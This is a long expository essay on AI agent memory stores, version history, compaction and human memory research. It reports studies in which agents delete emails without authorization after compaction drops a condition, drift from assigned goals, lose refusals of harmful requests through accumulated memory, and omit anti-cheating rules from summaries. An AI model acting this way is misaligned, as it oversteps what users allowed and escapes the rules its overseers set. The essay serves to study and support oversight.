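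Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. Many lessons are vague, such as advice to refine a search if it keeps returning unrelated results. Models also give retrieved lessons little weight compared with the current task. And sometimes the model already knows enough to do the task without transcripts or lessons. On one set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, Qwen3-32B scored 62 percent with its memory intact and 63 to 65 percent after the researchers altered the transcripts or the lessons.

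These experiments probably understate how much lessons affect behavior, because they mainly measured success rates. An agent could follow an altered lesson, take different steps and still finish the task. If a lesson recommends what the model would have done anyway, removing it will also change nothing, even though the agent's behavior matches the lesson.

There is also good evidence that agents follow condensed lessons and sometimes fail because of them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and attributed 52 percent of the failures to an entry the agent had followed. The most common problem, in 70 cases, was that the entry was wrong. For example, according to one stored rule, a task involving a lamp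 was finished once an object sat beside the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, although the transcript the rule was drawn from contradicted it. The other 48 percent of the failures had no visible link to memory, and some would have happened anyway because model output varies randomly.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues linked every lesson to the transcript it came from and encouraged the agent to check the transcript when in doubt. The table shows averages across eight sets of tasks. The last column covers tasks that the agent had solved in most of its earlier runs without memory.

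| | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on running the tasks again) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to transcripts | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Lessons alone raised the score by 7.5 points, which is evidence against the idea that agents ignore them. The difference probably comes from what the entries contain. Lee and colleagues' lessons had to state what to do and when, and many concerned the rules of a particular simulated world, which a model would not know from training. Similarly, Hu and Ramachandran found that when a task depended on a fact that appeared only in memory, such as a user's usual airline, their models acted on an outdated version 92 to 100 percent of the time.

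The fourth premise of the comparison with human memory, that later behavior draws on the changed memory, holds much better for some entries than for others. General advice such as "be careful with files" may have no effect on what the museum agent does. The line about what Ruth wants probably has more effect, because the model has no other source for that information. Ruth could test this by running the May request several times with the line and several times without it, using copies of the recordings.

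### How often people read the notes

There seem to be no good figures on how often users or developers read stored memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made 95 percent of them without a direct request from the user, though users may have looked at the entries later. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, two participants discussed inspecting, changing or deleting stored memories, but the study was not designed to measure how common this is.

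A single store could also be far too large for anyone to check by hand, since Anthropic's limits allow it to hold about 50 million tokens.

Most entries may not need much checking. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an average of 84 percent of ChatGPT's memory entries overlapped directly with the user's text, and most were faithful to the conversation. A few went slightly beyond what the user had written. Inferences like these, or like the museum agent's "routine files", probably most need checking, because the user never said them.

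## Version history, restoring and freezing

An agent's memory store can be built to keep earlier versions of its text, and two systems now in use normally do this. The third premise of the comparison, that a changed memory goes unnoticed because no earlier version survives, therefore does not always hold. A change can still go unnoticed if nobody reads the earlier version.

### Versions in Anthropic's stores

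Every change to a memory in one of Anthropic's stores creates a new version that nobody can edit afterwards. According to Anthropic's technical reference, *Memory Versions*, each version records the text, the time, whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and whether a human user, a program or an agent's session made it. For an agent, the record names the session but not the person who started it, so an inspector has to look up the session to learn more.

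Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days. It keeps the recent versions of an existing memory regardless of age, so a note that the agent rarely edits may keep its whole history, while one that it rewrites every day can lose its early versions after a month. Versions remain after a single memory is deleted, but deleting the whole store destroys them. Developers who want a longer record have to export the versions.

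Redaction is the only way to alter an old version, and it is meant for leaked passwords, personal data and users' deletion requests. It blanks the text and the file path but leaves the record of who made the change and when. To redact the current version of a memory, someone must first replace that version or delete the memory.

To undo a change, a person or program fetches the old text and writes it back. This creates a new version, so the mistake stays in the history.

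When two sessions share a store, one might overwrite an edit it has never seen. To prevent this, a program can send its update with a hash, a 64-character string computed from the text it last read. If the stored text has changed since then, the service rejects the update and the program has to read the memory again. The check is optional and doesn't assess the quality of an edit, so an agent can still read a careful note and replace it with a careless one.

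A developer can also attach a store to a session as read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. People can still edit the store, as can other sessions with write access. Archiving a store makes it permanently read-only, but no new session can use it afterward.

### Letta's Git repositories

Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, stores that memory in Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to their code. According to Letta's *MemFS*, every agent has its own Git repository of text files. The agent edits the files and then commits them, which saves their new state to the history. Letta has its agents describe what changed in a message with each commit. The company hosts the repositories of cloud agents, but people who run an agent only on their own computer have to make their own backups.

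Git keeps committed states for as long as the repository exists, with no 30-day limit, unless someone with full control of the repository rewrites its history.

A Letta agent can also look up its own earlier notes with ordinary Git commands. In Anthropic's system, the files an agent opens contain only the latest text, and developers get older versions through a separate interface. Unless a developer passes those on, the agent can't consult them, much like Bartlett's participants, who couldn't look back at earlier versions of the story.

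### Reorganizing a copy

Over many sessions, a store collects duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature, still a research preview, in which a Claude model cleans these up. The developer supplies one store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The model works on a copy of the store, where it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest information and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The developer can give general guidance, such as to focus on coding style, but a request to change a particular sentence usually has no effect.

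The original store stays unchanged, so the developer can compare it with the new one, then either attach the new store to future sessions or discard it. People have no earlier copy of their memories to return to if the changes made during sleep turn out badly.

This protection lasts only as long as the original store. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting that store after the switch, and deleting it also deletes its version history.

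Letta has a feature of the same name, described in its *Memory & dreaming*. Background agents review recent conversations and update a separate working copy of the memory. Their changes merge back automatically, without anyone approving them first, but Git keeps the earlier state. Before larger reorganizations, the system backs up the whole memory.

### Finding and reversing a lost condition

Suppose that on 2 June the museum agent writes down a new instruction from Ruth, and that on 16 June another session shortens it.

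| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Delete duplicate recordings only after Ruth confirms that the original tape plays. |
| 16 June | Delete duplicate recordings. |

In Anthropic's system, Ruth can list the versions of this note and see that a session modified it on June 16. She fetches the June 2 and June 16 texts and runs a diff, a program that marks every difference between them, which shows that the condition about the tape is gone. If Ruth can't remember whether she dropped the condition herself, she can check the transcript of that session. She then writes the June 2 text back and includes the hash of the June 16 text, so that the update fails if the agent has edited the note since then.

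With Letta, she could restore this one file from an earlier commit. Letta also has a command that restores a backup, but it overwrites the entire memory, including any good notes the agent has written since the backup. Neither system can bring back recordings that the agent deleted while the shorter note was in place.

Ruth had to know which note to look at. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find the right version from an ordinary request to undo something. The system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every change and searches short descriptions of the changes. On long conversations from LoCoMo, the system's top result was the right snapshot only 20.5 percent of the time.

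Restoring a snapshot worked better than telling a model to ignore what came later. Su and colleagues asked three small models questions as if the later conversations had never happened, and scored how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones. The models scored 1 to 3 out of 100 when they were only told to disregard later information, and 31 to 39 after ChronoMem restored the snapshot it had selected. An agent can act as if it had never learned something if the text is gone from both its store and its context window.

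### What people have instead

People can check some memories against outside records. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors reported the returns on their trades first from memory and then from their account statements. The remembered returns were 4.4 percentage points higher on average. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes research on how Americans remembered the attacks of September 11, 2001. News coverage and conversation corrected people's errors about the attacks themselves. But no newspaper reported how each person had heard the news, and ten years later people had forgotten many of those details but were still confident in their memories of them.

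A bank statement, though, is a record of the trade, not an earlier copy of the investor's memory of it. Outside records can also mislead people if someone tampers with them. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered the answers people had just given about an event they had witnessed. Most participants then justified an answer they had never given, and the false answers affected most of those people's later reports. Versions that nobody can edit protect against this sort of tampering.

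An agent can keep using a read-only note without changing its text, but people can't freeze a memory and keep using it. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* found that people's descriptions of events from their own lives became more consistent and more detailed with repeated recall, but did not change with the passage of time. In *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024) found that practice at recalling Bartlett's ghost story both strengthened and distorted people's recollection of it.

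### Errors that reviewers miss

A version history is useful only if someone reads it, and it may be long. Anthropic now allows 10,000 memories in a store, up from 2,000 earlier in 2026, and each memory can have many versions. Developers could have another model read the history, but models are much worse at detecting missing information than false information.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes on medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note in each pair had a single fact removed, added or altered. Model reviewers of eight designs scored each note against the consultation transcript. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact had been removed. Guessing would give 50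 percent.

Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves a reviewer with nothing to check. Their best remedy was to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The model still flagged only 37 percent of the notes with omissions, along with 6 percent of the sound ones. This weakness may be specific to models, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

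*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap when models correct lists of acceptable answers that contain wrong items or lack right ones. Two smaller models caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong items but only 10 and 15 percent of the missing ones. A larger model found 38 percent of the missing items but also proposed about five unnecessary additions to every list that was already correct.

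A version history makes omissions easier to find, because the old text still contains the missing words. It is better to compare the versions with a diff. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy side by side, and they still missed deletions that a simple program could have found. Newer models may do better, but a diff takes very little compute and shows every deleted word. The reviewer, human or model, then only has to judge whether each deletion matters.

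Comparing versions works best for small edits. After a dream, so many entries may have moved or merged that the diff marks nearly everything. A comparison also can't reveal a fact that the agent left out of its first entry. A reviewer could find that fact only in the raw log.

### The cost of never revising

If edits are risky and hard to review, a developer might have the agent only add new entries and never change old ones. This append-only approach causes problems when the facts change.

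In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure how outdated memories can hurt an agent's performance. The agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. At first the agent's memory of past successes was a good guide, but in the third phase the rule reversed and the remembered tool failed. Over 50 runs, an agent with append-only memory succeeded on 21 percent of the tasks in that phase, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory.

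TEPA, their own system, succeeded on 95 percent by retiring entries that had stopped working. It files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the later outcomes that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*f*). It retires the entry if (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. By this rule alone, an entry with ten successes would stay in use through 24 failures in a row. A second, faster rule retires any entry whose recent success rate is below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. Retired entries go into an archive that people can inspect but the agent's search can't return. TEPA can reinstate an entry if new evidence supports it.

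| | Append-only | No memory | Overwriting | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools after the reversal | 21.0% | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Following user preferences after a reversal | 13.8% | 83.7% | – | 87.2% |
| Answering questions about updated facts | 58.3% | – | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Overwriting did not help with the tools because the simulated agent recorded only its successes. It kept choosing the remembered tool and failing, so it never overwrote the old entry.

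The first two rows come from simple programs that follow fixed rules, which Zhou and colleagues used to isolate the effect of memory. A language model, by contrast, might switch tools after repeated failures. The third row comes from a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In that test, the new facts came as plain statements, and overwriting the old ones did as well as TEPA.

TEPA did not always help. Across all phases of the preference test, it did about as well as no memory. On questions about a very long history, it got none right, while append-only memory got 35 percent. It also depends on correct keys. When the researchers corrupted 20 percent of the keys, success after the tool reversal fell from 95 to 78 percent.

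Language models can be misled by an old entry even when the correction appears alongside it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the outdated statements often matched facts the models had learned in training, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "current" ones were invented.

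An agent can avoid this problem without deleting old entries if it keeps them out of the context window when it needs the current facts. *PACMI* (2026) similarly notes that an outdated memory may be useless for a decision but still valid as a historical record. Anthropic's versions and Letta's commits already work this way, since the agent normally reads only the current files.

Somebody still has to notice when an entry, even a frozen one, is out of date. If Ruth leaves the museum, a read-only instruction to ask her before deleting recordings will keep sending the agent to the wrong person. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on changes that nobody states outright. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg and then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model handled 55.2 percent of such questions correctly. An agent that misses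 such a change leaves the old note as it is, so the version history contains no edit for a reviewer to find.

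## Separating the store from the model, and where values reside

Restoring an old note helps only if the agent's behavior depended on that note. Some of an agent's reliable behavior comes from its weights, which editing its notes can't change. Testing the fourth premise, that later values and conduct draw on the changed memory, therefore requires finding out how much of an agent's conduct comes from its notes and how much from its weights. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) suggests that, roughly, weights hold general knowledge and tendencies while external memory holds an agent's own experiences and decisions. Goals, however, can be in the weights, the store or the context window.

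### Four operations

A store is separable from a model if people can move, copy or delete the store without altering the model. Suppose that the museum agent now asks Ruth before deleting anything that might be the only copy, and she wants to know whether this caution comes from its notes or its training. She can set up a test folder and repeat one request several times under each of these conditions:

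- She removes the store. If the agent stops asking, its caution depended on the notes. If it still asks, the notes were not necessary.
- She gives the same model a different store, perhaps from an agent whose archivist always wanted quick deletions. If the agent stops asking, stored text can override whatever caution the model has from training.
- She gives the same store to a different model. If the new model doesn't ask, the notes were not enough by themselves. If it does ask, the caution may have come with the notes, or training may have made both models careful.
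- She copies the store and gives the copies to two agents that run on the same model. They start out alike, so any lasting difference between them comes from what happens to each one afterwards.

Copying also lets Ruth run the other tests without risking the original. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether two processes with the same memory are both the original agent. It treats an agent as the same one over time if its identity, memory and code persist, even if the model is replaced. Ruth's tests can show how the agent's conduct changes, but they can't determine whether to call it the same agent.

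A preference resides in the store if it comes and goes with the store, whichever model reads it, and in the weights if it survives every change of store but changes with the model. Many preferences will fit neither description. A note that Ruth wants to be asked first works only if the model's training makes it responsive to users' wishes. Notes that make no difference to an already careful model might make a less careful one cautious.

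### One store and three kinds of model

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had one model build a store, another edit it and others use it. GPT-5.4 wrote advice for ALFWorld's simulated household chores, based on expert solutions that the researchers had sorted by type of chore. GPT-5-nano then kept updating the advice in batches, using the same solutions. Finally, three Qwen3.5 models (27, 9 and 4 billion parameters) attempted chores with the store at various stages of the updating.

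The store became less useful to all three Qwen models as the updates continued, and its usefulness sometimes dropped sharply between one test and the next. Zhang and colleagues found in several experiments, including this one, that continual rewriting damages a store. The weights of the Qwen models never changed, so the decline came from the text. Testing three models made it less likely that the result reflected one model's quirks, though a model from another family might have performed better with the damaged advice.

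The experiment measured competence at chores, not values. But a rule about what to protect could pass from writer to reader in the same way, and an editor could weaken it before it reached the reader. In humans, the same person normally forms a memory, revises it and acts on it, so Bartlett's chains of retellings are a closer match for Zhang and colleagues' setup than anything in one person's memory.

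### What people keep when they lose their memories

Nobody can swap or copy a person's memories, but amnesia comes fairly close to removing them. Many people with amnesia lose their memories of particular events but keep much of their general knowledge, including facts about themselves.

Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, studied W.J., an 18-year-old student who had hit her head in a fall. Five days later she couldn't recall a single event from the previous six or seven months, which covered roughly her whole time at college. She rated how well each of 80 traits described her at college, then did so again four weeks later, when her memories had returned. Her two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.78 for women with no memory loss. W.J.'s ratings during her amnesia had a correlation of 0.65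 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the comparison couples.

W.J. might have described what she was like in high school, which she remembered better. To check, the researchers had her rate her high school self while she was still amnesic. Those ratings correlated only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, so she seems to have known something about how college had changed her. Klein and colleagues concede that she may still have drawn on older memories, or that the trait words may have reminded her of events their memory test had missed.

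Patients with more severe amnesia make these explanations less plausible. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. could not recall anything he had ever done. When he judged his own traits from a list on two occasions, his two sets of answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and his answers agreed with his mother's 73 percent of the time. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports the case of D.B., a 78-year-old man who, after a heart attack, could not recall any experience from his life. He had also lost some general knowledge, and thought that British explorers had discovered America in the 1800s. Yet his ratings of his own traits matched his daughter's ratings of him about as closely as healthy people his age matched their children's ratings of them (0.64 against 0.62). His ratings of his daughter barely matched her ratings of herself (0.23,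 against 0.61 in the healthy families).

Self-knowledge of this kind can go out of date. *Who Are You?* followed seven people who had lost the ability to form new memories. They described their own personalities consistently for a year, but their descriptions matched their caregivers' memories of them from before the injury better than their caregivers' current impressions. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) found the same in K.R., a woman with severe Alzheimer's disease who knew what she had been like before the illness but could not update that knowledge. So people may need new memories to revise their picture of themselves, even if they can keep the old picture without them.

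### Memory loss and moral character

Knowing one's traits is different from having values, and a person could still describe themselves as kind after they had stopped being kind. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied moral change more directly by surveying 248 people close to someone with a degenerative brain disease. Some patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest or indifferent to others. Others had Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents reported the patient's symptoms, how much each trait on a list had changed, and how far the patient still seemed like the same person.

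Change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of seeming like someone else. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The corresponding increase for language loss was 0.15 standard deviations, and memory loss had no measurable effect. In line with this, patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed and those with ALS the least.

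The survey measured how patients seemed to other people. It held moral change constant when estimating the effect of memory loss, so it would miss any effect memory loss had through changes in moral character. Still, many respondents had watched someone lose their memories and did not conclude that the person was gone.

Other evidence suggests that moral values can survive severe amnesia. H.M., the best-known amnesic patient, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin's description of him as altruistic and courteous, with "beliefs, desires and values that are always present", though this is one researcher's impression. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* includes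 a study in which 26 people with Alzheimer's disease retained their knowledge of moral norms.

Some moral judgments do change. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave moral dilemmas to five men with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory for events depends on. In one, a submarine captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured sailor who is going to die anyway. The patients approved of this kind of killing 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for healthy men. They answered other moral questions, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet, much as the healthy men did. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, also found amnesic patients less willing to accept harm for a greater good, though they describe earlier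 results as inconsistent.

The patients in McCormick and colleagues' study may not have lost a value. People also use the hippocampus to imagine scenes, and the patients reported that they did not tend to picture these dilemmas, whereas the healthy men pictured them vividly. Because the patients did not clearly picture the lives that would be saved, they may have decided based on their horror at killing someone. Brain damage therefore does not cleanly remove a memory store, since it can also impair the person who would have used the memories, whereas deleting an agent's notes does not change its model.

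### Adding and removing notes about resisting pressure

If people's values depend only partly on remembered episodes, an agent's values might depend on its notes even less, because training shapes the model before it writes its first note. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues the opposite about future systems with general human-level abilities (AGI). Herd points out that people who can't learn are hard to employ for knowledge work, so agents that remember will have a large economic advantage. But an agent that keeps learning after release accumulates new beliefs and behaviors, which may change its effective alignment, or how well its conduct matches what its developers intended. Herd counts any learning that outlasts a session as memory, including weight updates as well as notes.

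In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what stored text adds to a model's trained tendencies. They gave three models the same short description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. In one memory, a manager had asked the assistant to skip a verification step, and it had declined. Each model then faced workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields. It chose an option, someone pushed back, and it chose again. For comparison, the researchers repeated the runs without the description and memories but kept the instructions that set out the job and its rules.

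| | Followed the rules, with added text | Effect of the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant, and it moved Gemma from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. The other two behaved much the same with or without the text, which is what we would expect if trained dispositions dominate.

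Asking the models about their values would not have revealed any of this. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including runs where it later broke them.

The experiment was a fairly easy test for the view that training dominates. All three models followed the rules more than 90 percent of the time without the added text, so there was little room to improve. The text also recommended what training already favored. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, and an agent's own accumulated notes might affect it differently, especially if they conflict with its training or its instructions.

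### Swapping memories between agents

In Alisch, Murthy and colleagues' *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), the transplanted memories came from an agent with a very different character. Fifty agents running on the same Qwen3.5 model talked to one another on simulated social media. Each had a fixed persona describing who it was supposed to be, and a memory it wrote itself. In one run the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. At set times they copied the agents, swapped memories or personas between the copies, and gave the copies personality tests, without disturbing the simulation.

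The researchers placed the results on a scale where 0 was the center of the ordinary agents' results and 1 was the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. In the first pair they tested, an ordinary agent with the authoritarian agent's memories scored 0.66, and the authoritarian agent with an ordinary agent's memories scored 0.64. Across twenty pairs, an agent given another's memory or persona moved about 60 percent of the way toward the donor, and memory had a slightly larger effect. When the researchers restarted the simulation after two agents had exchanged memories and conversation histories, each agent behaved from its next turn like the one whose history it had received.

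This is strong evidence that stored text can redirect an agent, at least on this model. But all twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, and a milder agent might have had less influence. The agent's memories also contain some of its persona, because it chose what to write down and how to phrase it. The live test moved conversation histories too, so the store may not fully explain the results of that test.

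### Persona files

Some designers keep an agent's character and its accumulated notes in separate files to try to stop the notes from changing the character. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's role, style and lasting constraints in SOUL.md and its accumulated knowledge in MEMORY.md. The reasoning is that mixing the two makes behavior shift unpredictably as memory grows. Alisch and colleagues' agents had separate personas and memories, but the memories still influenced the agents, so separate files may not be enough.

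Removing a persona file has had mixed effects. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers ran five Claude Code agents in a simulated island world for 30 hours without their SOUL.md persona files and with shorter instructions. These agents took up about the same range of activities as agents with the files. This suggests the range came from the model and the surroundings, though a count of activities would not show differences in how the agents did them.

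*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a clearer effect on what an agent called itself. The researchers removed the persona of an agent named Paul partway through a conversation. The agent could still draw on what it had done as Paul, but it mostly answered as Claude, the underlying model, and sometimes explained that Paul was the bot's name. Its remembered history was not enough to maintain the persona, unlike in Alisch and colleagues' transplants. However, the two studies measured different things, and an agent could change its name without changing what it protects or refuses.

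### Experience that weakens safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so testing refusals is a good way to look for conflicts between an agent's notes and its training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated a memory of past work. The agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In a second test, with a different memory system, several models sometimes acted unsafely when they had records of past successes and failures, but none did so without memory.

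Training had produced the refusals that disappeared, and memory was enough to override them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. An agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones most similar to a new request as a guide. If nearly all of them show it doing what someone asked, a harmful request may look to the agent like another job of the same kind. The museum agent could develop a similar problem from a long record of deletions that Ruth was happy with, even though no single entry contained an instruction to be careless.

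Research on long tasks shows a related weakness. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents drifted from their goal to some extent, some much less than others. The study found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns in the preceding text as that text gets longer.

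Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximize profits, and they mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pushed them toward another. But when the researchers started them off with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often kept drifting. A model's general reliability in putting high-priority instructions first poorly predicted whether it would resist. The history was in the context window, not in a store, but an agent that reloads a raw log at the start of a session gives its model the same kind of text.

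Given these results, Herd's position and the opposing one are closer than they first seem. Stored text can redirect an agent only because training has made the model inclined to follow notes and continue established patterns. Better training might make models treat a record of past misconduct as a warning instead of an example. Until it does, a model that holds firm when someone argues with it can still go wrong by following its own records.

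### The same notes after a change of model

Developers regularly retire old models, so many agents will keep their notes when their weights change. Kang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. With identical added text, GLM and DeepSeek followed the rules at rates only 0.7 points apart, which is within the variation between two runs of the same model. Gemma and GLM differed by 3.3 points, and Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5, though the latter difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also added a statement that the agent's infrastructure had been updated but its values were unchanged, which made no significant difference for any model.

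Removing the text had a larger effect on Gemma (5.8 points) than replacing Gemma with GLM would have (3.3 points), but it had almost no effect on GLM. Keeping an agent's notes therefore may or may not preserve its values when the model changes, and a developer has to test the new model with the old notes to find out.

The closest human equivalent may be frontotemporal dementia, which can change how a person treats others while leaving many of their memories in place. In a survey by Strohminger and Nichols, people were more likely to feel they no longer knew a patient with this disease than one with Alzheimer's.

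## The model as author of its own summaries

When a new model takes over an agent's notes, it inherits whatever earlier models recorded. The second premise of the comparison with human memory is that a memory changes according to the rememberer's present beliefs and aims. Compaction is a good test of this premise because the model has to reduce hours of work to a page or two and select what to keep all at once.

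### How compaction works

Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a service that compacts an agent's working history automatically:

1. The service counts the tokens in each request. It starts compaction when the count passes a trigger, which is 150,000 tokens unless the developer sets another number.
2. It instructs the model to summarize. The default instruction asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings", so that the model can carry on with the task.
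3. The model writes the summary.
4. The service discards everything that came before the summary.
5. The model continues from the summary, and new messages build up after it until the count passes the trigger again.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version in which the developer's program can decide when to compact the conversation. The program can also keep the last few turns word for word, so that the summary covers only the older ones.

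This kind of summary is in the context window, not the text memory store. It still affects the store, because any note the model writes later in the session will draw on the summary instead of the full history. Some developers try to save the details first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* documents a tool from the institute that, by default, warns a model with a memory store to save what it needs before compaction begins. Compaction is riskier than Anthropic's dreams, which leave the original store intact. After compaction, the model can't look back at the history unless the developer has kept the raw log and given the model access to it.

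### A conclusion without its condition

Suppose that in August Ruth asks the museum agent to prepare 600 photographs for the museum's website, a job too long for one context window. Early on, the model reads some old letters and writes in its working history:

> The donor's nephew wrote in a letter that a newspaper printed the harbor photographs in 1925. If so, they are out of copyright and can go online. I have not found the newspaper.

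Two hundred photographs later, compaction starts. The model's summary includes this:

> The harbor photographs are out of copyright. Next step: upload them.

The summary keeps the conclusion but drops its condition (that a newspaper printed the photographs in 1925) and its source (the nephew's letter), so the model has no reason to look for the newspaper. The new sentence may be true, and it is useful for the job Ruth assigned.

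Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed that a loss like this can change what an agent does. They had an agent running on gpt-oss-120b read an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorize any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterward. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions in which the condition survived compaction and in 28 of the 75 in which it didn't.

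When the researchers repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing condition probably isn't the only cause. In one session Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

A short summary has to leave something out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions to rules are lost first, while the gist survives. A summary might record that a cancer drug works against several related proteins but omit the measurements of how well it works against each.

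Summaries also lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

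Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. When summarizing, the agents were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly.

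This is fairly good evidence for the premise's claim about aims, since what the model keeps during compaction depends heavily on the task it is trying to finish.

### How people's present shapes their past

Psychologists have described several ways a person's present changes their account of the past. In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) compared the self to a dictatorship that rewrites history. He argued that people remember events as more centered on themselves than they were, take credit for successes but not responsibility for failures, and resist changing their minds, partly by revising their memories to fit what they now think. In his view, these biases help keep a person's knowledge organized, much as controlling information helps keep a regime in power.

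Ross (1989), in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories*, proposed that people recall what they used to be like by starting from what they are like now and applying a theory about whether that sort of thing changes. Someone who thinks political opinions are stable will tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, while someone who expects to have changed can remember more change than there was.

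Michael Conway and Ross showed the second kind of error in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They had students rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve grades, but afterward the students who had taken it remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, which made it look as if they had improved. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

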